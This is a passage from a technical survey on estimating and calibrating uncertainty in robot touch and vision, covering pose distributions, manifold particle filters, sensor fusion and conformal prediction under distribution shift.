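Here s is the new set of readings, k(s, s) is the variance before any data, the vector k holds the similarities between s and the stored examples, K holds the similarities among those examples, and σₙ² is the noise variance. The variance grows when the new readings are unlike the stored ones. But the measured forces affect it only through a few constants fitted to the whole dataset, so a poor fit in one part of the range does not increase the variance there.

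Han supports the variance with a recording in which the true force stays within one stated standard deviation of the estimate. If the errors were normal and the variance calibrated, the true force should be outside that band 32% of the time, so staying inside it throughout suggests that the variance is too large. One recording also contains too few independent errors to be a good test of calibration.

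Han also cites a theorem that bounds the error by β times the stated standard deviation. With Han's 2,000 training examples and a 90% probability that the bound holds, the formula gives a β above 300 for any sensor whose signal is stronger than its noise. The experiments use β = 1, so the theorem does not justify the controller's safety margin.

Rapuano and colleagues ran the only real calibration test of the three. Their network predicts a variance for each of its six outputs. They grouped the held-out images by predicted standard deviation and compared it with the actual error in each group. The two agreed closely over most of the range, though less well for the tilt angles. Levi and colleagues proposed this agreement as the condition for calibrated numeric predictions.

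The held-out images were a random selection from the same 10,000 presses, with the same three skins and metal plate. Rapuano and colleagues then used the network, without retraining, to press on a plywood board that a person was moving. The fingertip had a new skin, and the season had changed from winter to summer. The table compares the typical force errors (root mean square) in the two settings.

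| Force direction | Held-out images | Moving board | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways, first axis | 0.051 N | 0.271 N | 5 |
| Sideways, second axis | 0.054 N | 0.755 N | 14 |
| Perpendicular | 0.206 N | 1.069 N | 5 |

The robot was trying to hold a perpendicular force of 2.5 N, so an error of 1.07 N is large. To stay calibrated, the stated standard deviations would have had to grow by the same factors as the errors. Rapuano and colleagues did not repeat the calibration test on the board, so it is unknown whether the standard deviations grew that much. Too many conditions changed at once to identify which one caused the larger errors.

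### One touch, many poses

A fingertip receives the same signal almost anywhere on the flat face of a box, and the opposite face may feel identical. A single touch can therefore be consistent with a range of poses of the box, and often with several separate ranges.

Bauza, Bronars and Rodriguez (2022), in *Tac2Pose*, compute a distribution over poses from the first touch of a known object:

1. A network reduces the gel image to a contact shape, a black-and-white mask of where the object touches the gel. It learned this from 10,000 real touch images of 32 shapes, none of them taken from the test objects.
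2. A simulator computes the contact shape that the object would leave in each of a dense set of poses.
3. A second network, trained only on these simulated shapes, converts each shape to a list of numbers, so that similar poses get similar lists.
4. The software compares the new contact shape with all the simulated ones and gives every pose a probability according to how well it matches.

In tests with 20 real objects, the pose estimates were accurate when the finger touched a distinctive feature. Otherwise, the distribution spread over several poses. Touching the object with both gripper fingers narrows the distribution, because a pose must fit both contact shapes and the distance between the fingers. For five objects, Bauza and colleagues replaced the manufacturer's 3D model with a scanned one, which increased the error by 0.2 to 1.5 mm.

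Bauza and colleagues point out that the right match only needs to be better than the alternatives, not perfect. That is enough to find the best pose, but for the probabilities to be correct, the scores must also fall at the right rate as the match gets worse. If they fall too steeply, the distribution peaks in the right place but is overconfident.

*simPLE* (2023) presents a method, also learned in simulation, that uses vision and touch to pick up, localize, regrasp and precisely place objects.

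### Why ordinary particle filters fail at contact

A robot that touches an object several times has to update its belief after each touch. A particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of sampled poses, can handle a belief with several peaks, but contact is a problem because a finger touching a surface is at exactly zero distance from it. Klingensmith, Koval and colleagues (2016), in *The Manifold Particle Filter for State Estimation on High-dimensional Implicit Manifolds*, point out that a randomly sampled state has zero probability of lying on the set of states in contact.

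In practice the sensor has some tolerance, so a few particles remain. Suppose 1,000 particles represent the distance to the glass jar, with a standard deviation of 4 mm, and the finger touches the glass at the most likely distance. If the filter keeps particles within 0.1 mm of contact, about 20 remain. With a sensor ten times more precise, about two remain. If the sensor also measures where along the finger the contact is, and the filter keeps only particles that match to within 0.1 mm in both directions, the expected number is 0.4, so usually none remain.

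The ordinary filter therefore performs systematically worse as the sensor's resolution and update rate increase, as Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa (2015) found in *Pose estimation for planar contact manipulation with manifold particle filters*. *Realtime State Estimation with Tactile and Visual sensing. Application to Planar Manipulation* (2017) describes the same problem when a filter combines very accurate touch readings with much less accurate camera readings.

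A common workaround is to make the particle filter assume more sensor noise than there really is, so that more particles survive. Koval and colleagues object that this discards the most useful property of a contact sensor, the sharp difference between touching and not touching, and that the belief can drift from the correct one.

Their manifold particle filter changes how the particles are sampled. By Bayes' rule,

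belief after the touch ∝ P(touch reading | pose) × belief before the touch

An ordinary filter draws poses from the second factor and weights them by the first. The manifold filter does the same while nothing touches the sensor. When the sensor detects contact, the filter swaps the two factors:

1. It draws new poses from the contact manifold, the set of poses in which the object touches the active sensor without overlapping it.
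2. It moves the old particles according to the robot's last motion.
3. It weights each new pose by how densely the moved particles crowd around it.
4. It resamples, so that likely poses multiply and unlikely ones disappear.

Every particle is now consistent with the touch, and the weights preserve the robot's earlier estimate. In simulation, Koval and colleagues found the new filter faster and more accurate than an ordinary particle filter. They also used it on a real robot to track objects as it pushed them.

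Drawing poses from the manifold is the difficult part. Koval and colleagues computed the manifold exactly for flat polygons. They also simulated likely pushes in advance and stored the resulting contacts, which worked equally well. Neither approach scales to the six or more dimensions of a robot arm. Klingensmith and colleagues, who estimated the arm's joint angles from touch, instead sampled states near the old particles and shifted each one until the sensor just touched the surface.

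The manifold filter relies on the sensor to distinguish contact from no contact. Klingensmith and colleagues assume that the sensor never gives a false positive and that the surroundings are known and static. If a worn sensor gave a false positive, the filter would place every particle on a surface that the finger had not reached, and the belief would be narrow but wrong.

*Diffusion-based Inverse Model of a Distributed Tactile Sensor for Object Pose Estimation* (Marić, Caroleo and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to propose object poses for a particle filter. The sensor is a sleeve of pressure elements around a cylindrical tool. The diffusion model, trained entirely in simulation, takes one reading from the sleeve and generates varied object poses that could have caused it. A geometric step then shifts each pose so that the object just touches the tool. The particle filter mixes these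 poses with its existing particles and weights them all, so poses that do not fit the earlier touches lose weight.

The robot can start without knowing where the object is, as long as it knows the object's shape and the object lies on a flat surface. In simulated and real tests, the method was more accurate and needed fewer samples than filters that draw new particles only near old ones. These results don't show whether its uncertainty estimates are calibrated.

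### Estimating the state of contact

A controller must also detect whether the finger is touching anything and whether the object is slipping. Many systems use thresholds for this. Rapuano and colleagues' controller registers contact when the estimated indentation exceeds 0.7 mm and registers the end of contact when it falls below 0.5 mm. The gap between the two values prevents rapid switching. Han's robot gradually loosens its grip and registers a slip when the measured force drops below 75% of the commanded force.

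A threshold gives a yes or no without a probability, and its reliability depends on the size of the sensor's errors. The indentation error on held-out images was 0.175 mm, so the 0.7 mm threshold is four times the typical error, and false alarms should be rare. If the indentation error grew fivefold on the plywood board, as the perpendicular force error did, the typical error would exceed the threshold.

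The alternative is to keep a probability for each contact state. A box near a wall may be clear of it, touching it with one edge, or flat against it. The possible motions are simpler once the contact state is fixed, since a box flat against a wall can only slide along it or move away. A Kalman filter, which tracks a best guess and a covariance, can then estimate the pose. *Efficient State Estimation with Constrained Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filter* (2023) uses particles for the contact states and a Kalman filter for the pose. It cites earlier results showing that this requires fewer particles and gives more accurate estimates. Some such filters also use a graph of which contact states can follow which, so that the belief cannot jump between states that are physically far apart.

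The extended Kalman filter has a weakness at contact because it approximates curved relationships with straight lines. *Realtime State Estimation with Tactile and Visual Sensing* (2018) warns that a poor approximation leads to a poor estimate.

### Combining vision and touch

Suppose a camera system puts the surface of an object at 0 mm, with a true standard deviation of 4 mm, and a touch sensor puts it at 5 mm, with a true standard deviation of 1 mm. If the errors are independent and normal, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

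combined estimate = (0/4² + 5/1²) / (1/4² + 1/1²) = 5 / 1.0625 = 4.7 mm

combined standard deviation = √(1 / 1.0625) = 0.97 mm

The result is close to the touch reading and slightly more accurate than touch alone. Now suppose the vision model is overconfident and reports a standard deviation of 1 mm. Both estimates get equal weight, so the combined estimate is 2.5 mm, with a stated standard deviation of √(1/2) = 0.7 mm. The actual standard deviation is

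√(0.5² × 4² + 0.5² × 1²) = 2.06 mm

The robot would have done better to ignore the camera. The robot's 90% intervals now contain the true position only 43% of the time. The table shows other combinations, with true standard deviations of 4 mm for vision and 1 mm for touch in every row.

| Stated for vision | Stated for touch | Combined estimate | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation |
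|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 1 mm | 4.7 mm | 0.97 mm | 0.97 mm |
| 1 mm | 1 mm | 2.5 mm | 0.71 mm | 2.06 mm |
| 8 mm | 1 mm | 4.9 mm | 0.99 mm | 0.99 mm |
| 4 mm | 0.5 mm | 4.9 mm | 0.50 mm | 0.99 mm |

Overstating the weaker sensor's error adds almost no error to the result here, while understating it doubles the result's error. When touch is overconfident, the estimate is only slightly less accurate, but its stated standard deviation is half what it should be, which would mislead a planner that computes risk from it.

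A vision system can easily report a standard deviation of 1 mm instead of 4 mm. If a filter averages 16 images and treats their errors as independent, it divides the standard deviation by √16 = 4. But averaging does not reduce the constant offset from a misaligned camera.

Disagreement between the sensors can reveal the mistake. If both standard deviations really were 1 mm, the two estimates would differ by 5 mm or more only about once in 2,500 cases. With the true standard deviations, they differ by that much in 22% of cases. A filter can run this check at every step and widen its uncertainty, or reject a reading, when large disagreements occur more often than expected.

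Vision can also settle which of several poses produced a touch reading. Bauza and colleagues found that filtering their touch distribution with a rough prior, which could come from a camera, often gave a much better estimate than the prior alone, even when the touch was ambiguous. Overconfidence does more harm in this situation. Suppose a finger rests in one of several identical grooves, 10 mm apart, and the vision estimate lies 4 mm from one groove and 6 mm from the next. With the true standard deviation of 4 mm, the probabilities are about 65% for the nearer groove and 35% for the farther one. If the stated standard deviation is 1 mm instead, the computed probability of the farther groove falls to 0.005%, but the robot would still be wrong by 10 mm about a third of the time.

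### Filters that learn their noise levels

Developers often set a filter's noise levels by hand, which is difficult when the input is an image and its reliability changes from moment to moment. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Sensor Fusion with Differentiable Filters*, study filters that learn these levels from data. Neural networks convert each sensor's signal into a measurement and a noise level, and an ordinary filter combines them. The filter's calculations are differentiable, so training can adjust the networks to reduce the error of the final estimate. A network can thus learn to give a camera image less weight when the hand covers the object.

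Lee and colleagues found that such filters were about as accurate as LSTMs, general-purpose networks with a memory. Unlike LSTMs, the filters let a developer inspect the measurement and noise level for each sensor.

A filter can give accurate estimates even if its learned noise levels are poorly calibrated. In the fusion example, standard deviations of 8 mm for vision and 2 mm for touch give the same estimate of 4.7 mm as the true values of 4 mm and 1 mm, because the weights depend only on their ratio. But the computed standard deviation of the result doubles, from 0.97 to 1.94 mm. Training that minimises only the error in the final estimate therefore cannot distinguish between the two pairs. Training on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the filter's output can, because the NLL also depends on the computed standard deviation.

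Rapuano and colleagues instead fitted the noise levels to labelled touch images before connecting the network to a filter. The resulting noise levels are correct for single images, but the filter treats errors in successive images as independent, and a worn skin may bias them all in the same direction. Training through the filter can partly compensate by learning larger noise levels, if the training sequences contain the same kind of persistent error.

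## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

The methods described so far produce uncertainty estimates that may not be calibrated, and a developer has to test them to find out. Conformal prediction uses the results of such a test to size a prediction set, such as an interval of distances or a region of poses, so that it contains the true value with a chosen probability. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of its errors. It requires only that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

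### Building the set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a four-step recipe. For the distance to the glass jar, with 200 calibration images and 90% coverage, it works as follows:

1. The developer collects 200 images that the network did not see in training and measures the true distance in each.
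2. Each image gets a score for how badly the network's output fits the true value. The simplest score is the size of the error, |true distance − estimate|.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 200 and α = 0.1, this is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, so the threshold q is the 181st smallest score.
4. For a new image, the set contains every distance whose score would be at most q, which is the interval from estimate − q to estimate + q.

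If the 181st smallest error is 6.6 mm and the network predicts that the glass is 10 mm ahead, the interval runs from 3.4 to 16.6 mm.

When the network also reports a standard deviation σ, the score can be the error divided by σ, and the interval becomes the estimate ± qσ. In the jar example, the network reports a standard deviation of 2 mm, but the true value is 4 mm. The threshold q is therefore about 3.3, twice what a calibrated network with normal errors would need, and the interval again extends about 6.6 mm either side. This has a similar effect to rescaling but doesn't require the errors to be normal.

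High coverage needs many calibration cases. The position in step 3 is past the end of the list with fewer than nine cases at 90% coverage, or fewer than 999 at 99.9%. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026), which applies the method to robots that map their surroundings, adds an infinite score to the end of the list, so with too few cases the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible value.

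### Why the coverage holds

Add the new image's score to the 200 calibration scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201. The interval contains the true distance exactly when the new score is no larger than the 181st smallest calibration score. At most 180 calibration scores are then smaller than the new one, so its rank is at most 181. Therefore

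P(true distance is in the interval) = 181/201 = 90.05%

For any n and α, the same argument gives a coverage of at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. The rounding in step 3 is necessary because the 180th smallest score would give a coverage of only 180/201, or 89.6%.

This argument does not depend on how accurate the network is. A poor network makes large errors on the calibration images, which raises the threshold and widens the intervals.

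### The luck of one calibration set

The 90.05% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. In practice the developer has only one, and if its 200 images happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low for every image that follows.

If the cases are independent, the actual coverage of a single threshold follows a Beta(181, 20) distribution, the same distribution as the 181st smallest of 200 random numbers between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points. Coverage is between 86% and 94% for about 94% of calibration sets and below 90% for 47%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically narrows the range to 88–92%.

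A developer who wants assurance about one particular threshold can choose a higher one. Taking the 188th smallest score instead of the 181st gives about 97% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that this assurance requires independent cases, not just exchangeable ones.

### From keypoints to a set of poses

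Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, extended the method to poses. They start from a network that locates keypoints, which are known points on the object's 3D model, in a colour image. For each keypoint k, the network outputs a heatmap, which gives every pixel a probability of being the right one. Let qₖ be the most probable pixel, pₖ its probability and yₖ the true location. The score of an image is

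score = largest value of pₖ × |yₖ − qₖ| over all keypoints

The score is highest when the network is confident and wrong. Calibration gives a threshold τ, and each keypoint in a new image gets a disc around qₖ with radius τ/pₖ, where pₖ is the peak probability. With τ = 0.5, the radius is 5 pixels if pₖ is 0.1 and 25 pixels if pₖ is 0.02. Another version of the score uses the spread of the 100 most probable pixels, which produces ellipses instead of discs.

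Because the score depends on the worst keypoint, all the true keypoints lie inside their discs at once with at least the chosen probability. Joint coverage would be lower if a developer calibrated each keypoint separately.

The discs then restrict the pose. Under a pose with rotation R and translation t, the camera sees the model point Yₖ at the pixel π(RYₖ + t), where π is the camera's projection. The pose set consists of

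all poses (R, t) with |π(RYₖ + t) − qₖ| ≤ τ/pₖ for every keypoint k

The true keypoints are the projections of the model points under the true pose, so the true pose is in the set exactly when every true keypoint is in its disc. The set therefore has the same coverage as the discs. Multiplying each disc condition by the point's depth and squaring it gives a quadratic inequality in the 12 entries of R and t. Further inequalities require the points to be in front of the camera.

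Checking whether a pose belongs to the set is easy, but the set has no simple shape. To get a single estimate, Yang and Pavone repeatedly choose three keypoints, draw a random point from each keypoint's disc, and compute the poses that fit those three points. They keep the poses that satisfy all the inequalities, typically about 100 from 1,000 attempts, and average them.

They also compute a worst-case error, the largest distance from this average pose to any pose in the set. An ordinary search could miss the farthest pose and return a bound that is too small, so they use a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem that allows all the original candidates and some additional ones. A solver can reliably find its maximum, which is always a valid bound because it is never smaller than the original maximum. In their tests the two maxima were almost always equal.

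### Results on partly hidden objects

Yang and Pavone tested the method on LineMOD Occlusion, a dataset of 1,214 images of eight objects on a table, and used 200 of the images for calibration. The pose sets contained the true pose in about 90% of cases when they requested 90% coverage, and in about 60% when they requested 60%. Coverage for each of the eight objects was generally within five percentage points of the requested level. The test set included the 200 calibration images, which pulls the measured coverage towards the requested level, but only slightly because they make up a sixth of the test images.

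The size of the sets varied much more. Many of the worst-case bounds were reasonably close to the actual error, but some allowed a rotation error of 180°, the largest possible, which gives no information about orientation. Most of the 180° bounds came from an egg box, a symmetric object whose orientation the annotators had apparently labelled inconsistently. Coverage is measured against the labels, so labelling errors widen the sets. The sets had to contain the inconsistent labels 90% of the time, and the egg box's keypoint regions were about ten times larger than those of the other objects.

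Each bound took about 8 seconds to compute. A cruder relaxation took about 0.1 seconds, but at 90% coverage its rotation bound was always at least 100°.

### What a robot can do with a pose set

A planner can require a grasp to work at every pose in the prediction set. If the set has 90% coverage and the contact model is correct, pose error will make such a grasp fail at most 10% of the time. This bound holds however many grasps the planner searches, because the choice of grasp does not affect whether the set contains the true pose. Unlike predicted success rates, the bound is therefore not subject to the optimizer's curse.

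The worst-case bounds are simpler to use than the full set. Suppose they are 8 mm for position and 4° for rotation. At a point 100 mm from the object's centre, the position error can then shift the surface by up to 8 mm and the rotation error by up to another 7 mm, so the gripper needs 15 mm of clearance there.

A robot can also decline to act. If no pose puts every keypoint in its disc, the set is empty, and at least one disc must have missed the true keypoint. A very large set is a reason to take another picture. However, acting only when the set is small weakens the guarantee. If the overall miss rate is 10% and the robot acts on half the images, all the misses could fall in that half, where the miss rate would then be 20%.

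The set does not assign probabilities to the poses inside it, so a planner cannot use it to calculate the risk of a grasp that works at most of those poses but not all. It also does not limit the error in the 10% of cases where the true pose is outside the set. To keep the risk from pose error below 0.1%, a robot would need a 99.9% set. This requires at least 999 calibration images, and the network's worst errors determine the set's size.

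### Faster and tighter bounds

Later work has concentrated on the slow final step, finding a simple shape that encloses the pose set. *CLOSURE* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) moves sampled poses in random walks towards the boundary of the set, then computes the smallest ball around the samples, separately for rotation and position. This took 0.19 seconds on a graphics card on LineMOD Occlusion. GRCC, an earlier method that computes a ball guaranteed to enclose the whole set, took 75 seconds on a workstation.

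Sampling is faster, but it can miss the farthest poses, so Gao and colleagues' ball may be too small. On average, its radius was 93% of GRCC's for rotation and 98% for position. The radius of the smallest ball that encloses the whole set lies between the two methods' radii, so the average shortfall is modest, but the bound is no longer guaranteed.

Gao and colleagues also calibrated FoundationPose, using its ten highest-scoring candidate poses instead of keypoints. The uncertainty was about 4° and 8 mm on a dataset of mostly unobstructed objects, almost ten times smaller than with the older keypoint networks they tested. Much of the looseness in earlier pose sets therefore came from the networks, not from conformal prediction.

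Shaikewitz and colleagues kept the enclosing guarantee, but their method, SLUE, computes an ellipsoid instead of a ball. A colour camera measures depth poorly, so the pose set is long and thin, and a ball that encloses it has to be as wide in every direction as the set is long. A ball of radius 50 mm has 100 times the volume of an ellipsoid that extends 50 mm along the line of sight and 5 mm sideways. SLUE searches for a weighted combination of the keypoint inequalities that implies the ellipsoid's inequality, which guarantees that every pose in the set lies inside the ellipsoid. In tests on three datasets, its position bounds were orders of magnitude smaller in volume than those of earlier methods, but its tightest rotation bounds were only about as good as theirs.

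The table gives mean running times on LineMOD Occlusion. Shaikewitz and colleagues used one computer to measure the times for SLUE and for their own implementation of Yang and Pavone's method. Gao and colleagues measured the other two.

| Method | Shape | Time per object | Encloses the whole pose set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Pavone's, loose version | Ball | 0.24 s | Yes |
| Yang and Pavone's, tight version | Ball | 3.7 s | Yes |
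| GRCC | Ball | 75 s | Yes |
| CLOSURE | Ball | 0.19 s (graphics card) | Not guaranteed |
| SLUE, loose version | Ellipsoid | 0.04 s | Yes |
| SLUE, tight version | Ellipsoid | 0.55 s | Yes |

Enclosing the pose set is useful only if the set has the requested coverage. Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated each keypoint separately, so their sets fell well short. At a requested 90%, the loose ellipsoids still contained the true pose 91.1% of the time on LineMOD Occlusion, because they are much larger than the sets. Shaikewitz and colleagues call this a coincidence. At a requested 60%, the ellipsoids contained the true pose only 45.8% of the time. SLUE accepts keypoint regions from any source, so a developer could give it regions calibrated on the worst keypoint. The ellipsoids would then be larger but have guaranteed coverage.

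### Scores that adapt to the case

The choice of score determines how useful the sets are. Suppose again that half the objects are opaque and half are glass, and that the position error has a standard deviation of 1 mm for opaque objects and 7 mm for glass ones. If the score is the plain error, every interval extends about 9 mm either side of the estimate, which covers practically all the opaque objects and 80% of the glass ones. If the score is the error divided by the correct standard deviation, the intervals extend 1.6 mm either side for opaque objects and 11.5 mm for glass ones, and cover 90% of each group.

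A network can learn such a score from data. The coverage proof still holds if developers train the network on one set of cases and calibrate on another, because the score is fixed before calibration.

In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) tested learned scores on a simulated mobile robot in five indoor environments. They made the robot's sensing unreliable by hiding obstacles, leaving some glass surfaces undetected and adding drift to its estimated position. A small network computed a safety margin for each point on the planned path from 20 features, such as the width of the passage. Calibration then added a fixed correction to the margin.

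In 1,250 trials per method, the robot succeeded 91.5% of the time with learned margins, 87.8% with a fixed conformal margin, and about 78% with neither. The learned margins lengthened the path by 4.5% and the fixed margin by 12.2%. The robot stayed farther from obstacles on average with the fixed margin than with the learned margins, but it failed more often. Kumar and colleagues explain that the learned margins let the robot pass closer to obstacles in wide passages but preserved clearance at doorways and corners.

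Kumar and colleagues also used learned scores to put intervals around the edges of detected objects in photographs. On three datasets, the intervals were 46% to 54% narrower than with a standard conformal score, at about 90% coverage. But coverage was 94.2% for small objects and 84.7% for large ones. They intended some of this difference, since they trained the network towards a lower coverage target for large objects.

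The image classification tests used a weighted average of five neighbouring scores instead of the corrected quantile. The proof does not cover this change, and coverage was below the 90% target on all five datasets, ranging from 88.0% to 89.9%. None of the experiments involved grasping or contact, so the size of the benefit for manipulation is unknown.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. In Chenni and colleagues' spacecraft tests, prediction sets calibrated on synthetic images to contain the true pose 90% of the time did so for only 66% of real images taken under harsh light.

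Even when exchangeability holds, 90% coverage is an average over images, so the set for a particular image may have a lower chance of being right. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any method with 90% coverage for every individual image must return an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time if the possible images form a continuous range. The calibration data almost never include the exact image in question, so the method cannot rule out any value y for its true distance. The interval must therefore contain each y with at least 90% probability.

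A developer can achieve coverage for a few broad groups, such as materials or contact modes, by calibrating separately for each one, though each group then has fewer calibration cases.

A method can have the right coverage and still be useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the extreme example of a method that returns the set of all possible values 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, which gives it exactly 90% coverage.

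Finally, the guarantee applies to one prediction at a time. The miss rates of successive sets can add up, as they do for separately calibrated keypoints, so guaranteeing 90% coverage over ten steps this way requires a 99% set at each step. Each set must get larger as the number of predictions rises. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses a separate conformal set for each joint of a person's body at each future time step. With 15 joints and 10 steps, there would be 150 sets. To keep the sum of their miss rates to 10%, each set could miss only about 0.07% of the time, which would require about 1,500 calibration cases.

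The alternative is to score a whole recorded sequence by its worst step, as Yang and Pavone score an image by its worst keypoint. A single threshold then covers all the steps together. However, each calibration case is a complete sequence, so 200 cases require 200 recorded motions, and the hardest steps determine the width of the prediction sets for all the other steps.

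## When calibration stops holding

Coverage measured in the laboratory carries over to real use only if the new cases resemble the calibration cases. Any difference between the two, called distribution shift, can arise when the world changes after calibration, when the robot's own plan takes it to viewpoints and states missing from the calibration data, or when the robot acts only on selected cases. Repeated measurements add to the problem by making a calibration set look larger than it is.

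### New objects, new light, worn sensors

Suppose a developer calibrates a robot on 180 images of opaque objects on a shelf and 20 of glass ones. As before, the position errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm for opaque objects and 7 mm for glass ones. The conformal threshold for 90% coverage is then about 2.2 mm, which covers 97% of the opaque objects and 25% of the glass ones. Later the shelf holds equal numbers of each. The network's accuracy on each material hasn't changed, but coverage falls to 61%.

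In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but a given image still implies the same distribution of true positions. A worn sensor causes concept shift. As a gel fingertip softens, the same touch image corresponds to a smaller force, so the errors measured during calibration are misleading even for images the robot has seen many times. A new object or a dimmer lamp can cause either kind of shift or both.

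### When the plan changes what the robot sees

Suppose a developer calibrates pose estimates from a wrist camera on images taken 60 cm above a table. To grasp a mug from the side, the planner lowers the camera to 15 cm, where the mug's body hides its handle. The planner has chosen a view that the calibration data did not contain, even though nothing in the room has changed. The optimizer's curse makes this worse, because a planner favours states where the model's errors make an action look good.

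Collecting calibration images while the planner runs does not fully solve the problem, because a new threshold changes the safety margin, which changes the robot's route and therefore its images. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a version of this problem with other agents nearby. When a robot widens its margin, the other agents react, which changes the errors in predicting their movements.

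According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some earlier methods recalibrate repeatedly under the current policy and account for the next update by bounding how much the scores can change. Such a bound is hard to obtain when the scores depend on camera images. Another approach keeps the planner inside a trusted region around the training data.

### Acting only on selected cases

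Suppose a robot arm approaches a shelf 1,000 times, and its 90% intervals for the free distance ahead contain the true distance 900 times. The arm moves fast only when the whole interval lies beyond 100 mm, which happens 120 times. In 60 of these cases the space is empty, and in the other 60 the depth camera has measured through a glass object to the wall behind it.

| Speed | Approaches | Wrong intervals | Miss rate |
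|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Slow | 880 | 40 | 4.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The overall coverage is exactly as promised, but half the fast movements head towards glass.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a similar result from drug discovery. More than 30% of the prediction sets that marked a compound as promising were wrong, although the nominal error rate was 1%. To correct this, they calibrate only on cases that the same selection rule would have chosen. This requires that the cases be exchangeable before selection and that the rule not depend on the order of the calibration data.

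Recalibrating only on cases that pass the selection rule leaves a smaller calibration set. If 12% of cases pass, about 24 of 200 calibration cases remain. That is enough for 90% coverage, but 99% coverage needs at least 99 selected cases, or about 825 in total. In the shelf example, the recalibrated intervals would be very wide because half the selected cases involve glass. If the robot then rejects some cases because of the new intervals, it makes a second selection that the calibration did not include.

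### A thousand frames worth twenty-five cases

Successive video frames show the same object in the same light from nearly the same place, so their errors are similar. Suppose a developer records 20 scenes with 50 frames each, and the correlation between misses in two frames of the same scene is 0.8. The number of independent cases that would measure coverage equally well is

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.8) ≈ 25

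With 1,000 independent cases, measured coverage of 90% would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 6 points for 25 cases. Recording more frames of the same 20 scenes does little to reduce this error, because the effective number of independent cases cannot exceed 20/0.8 = 25.

The developer can fix this by treating each scene as one case, either drawing one frame from it at random or scoring it by its worst frame, as with the recorded motions described earlier. Both methods require hundreds of different scenes.

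### Reweighting the calibration data

If the new mix of inputs is known, a developer can correct for it before the robot starts work. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight:

w(x) = (frequency of inputs like x in use) / (frequency in the calibration data)

The threshold is the smallest value such that cases with scores at or below it make up 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite. On the shelf, each opaque image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each glass image 0.5/0.1 = 5. The threshold rises from 2.2 mm to about 9 mm, which restores overall coverage to about 90%.

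Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to create a shift, which reduced the average coverage of ordinary 90% intervals to 82.2%. With the correct weights it was 90.8%, but it varied more from one random split of the data to the next. Weighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller, by a formula they quote:

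effective number of cases = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the shelf, this gives 72 cases instead of 200.

*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the two main assumptions. An input must imply the same distribution of outcomes as before, which is not true for the worn fingertip. Every kind of input that occurs in use must also have been possible during calibration. If a kind was possible but rare during calibration, the method becomes very cautious. With only two glass images among the 200, each glass image would have a weight of 50. A new glass image would then hold 20% of the total weight, more than the 10% allowed for misses, so its interval would be infinite.

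Even correct weights restore coverage only on average (*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications*, 2026), so the 9 mm threshold still misses about 20% of glass objects. The average is also taken over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows how far to raise the requested coverage level so that coverage holds with high probability for the one calibration set a developer has.

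In practice, developers have to estimate the weights from unlabelled images of the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) states that such quantities are hard to compute in high-dimensional spaces, which has held back practical use, and camera images are high-dimensional. Shift caused by the planner is even harder to handle. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), each new policy depends on past data and determines what data come next, so the cases are no longer independent, and simple weights do not account for that dependence.

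### Updating the threshold during use

Adaptive methods need no model of the shift. They change the threshold after every attempt:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, α is the accepted miss rate, and η is a step size. With η = 1 mm and α = 0.1, each miss widens the interval by 0.9 mm on either side and each success narrows it by 0.1 mm. Adding up the changes over T attempts gives

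average miss rate − α = (last threshold − first threshold) / (ηT)

If errors never exceed 20 mm, the threshold stays within a range of 21 mm. The average miss rate over the first 1,000 attempts is therefore within 2.1 percentage points of 10%, whatever caused the shift, but over the first 20 attempts the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

The robot also has to make mistakes before the threshold adapts. If it moves from a shelf where 2.2 mm is enough to one with only glass, where 90% coverage requires 11.5 mm, the threshold needs at least 11 misses to catch up. This is acceptable if a miss means a failed grasp and a second try, but not if it means a broken jar. The robot must also learn the true value after each attempt. It can measure the distance when a finger touches the glass, but if its arm passes an obstacle at a safe distance, it may never learn how wrong its estimate was.

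### Covering every state the planner might reach

A developer can also calibrate for the worst view in each scene, so that it no longer matters which views the planner chooses. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive With Confidence*, did this for a four-legged robot that walks through rooms it has not seen before. They started from an existing network, 3DETR, that draws boxes around obstacles. Mei, Dixit and colleagues give the full procedure in a longer version of the paper:

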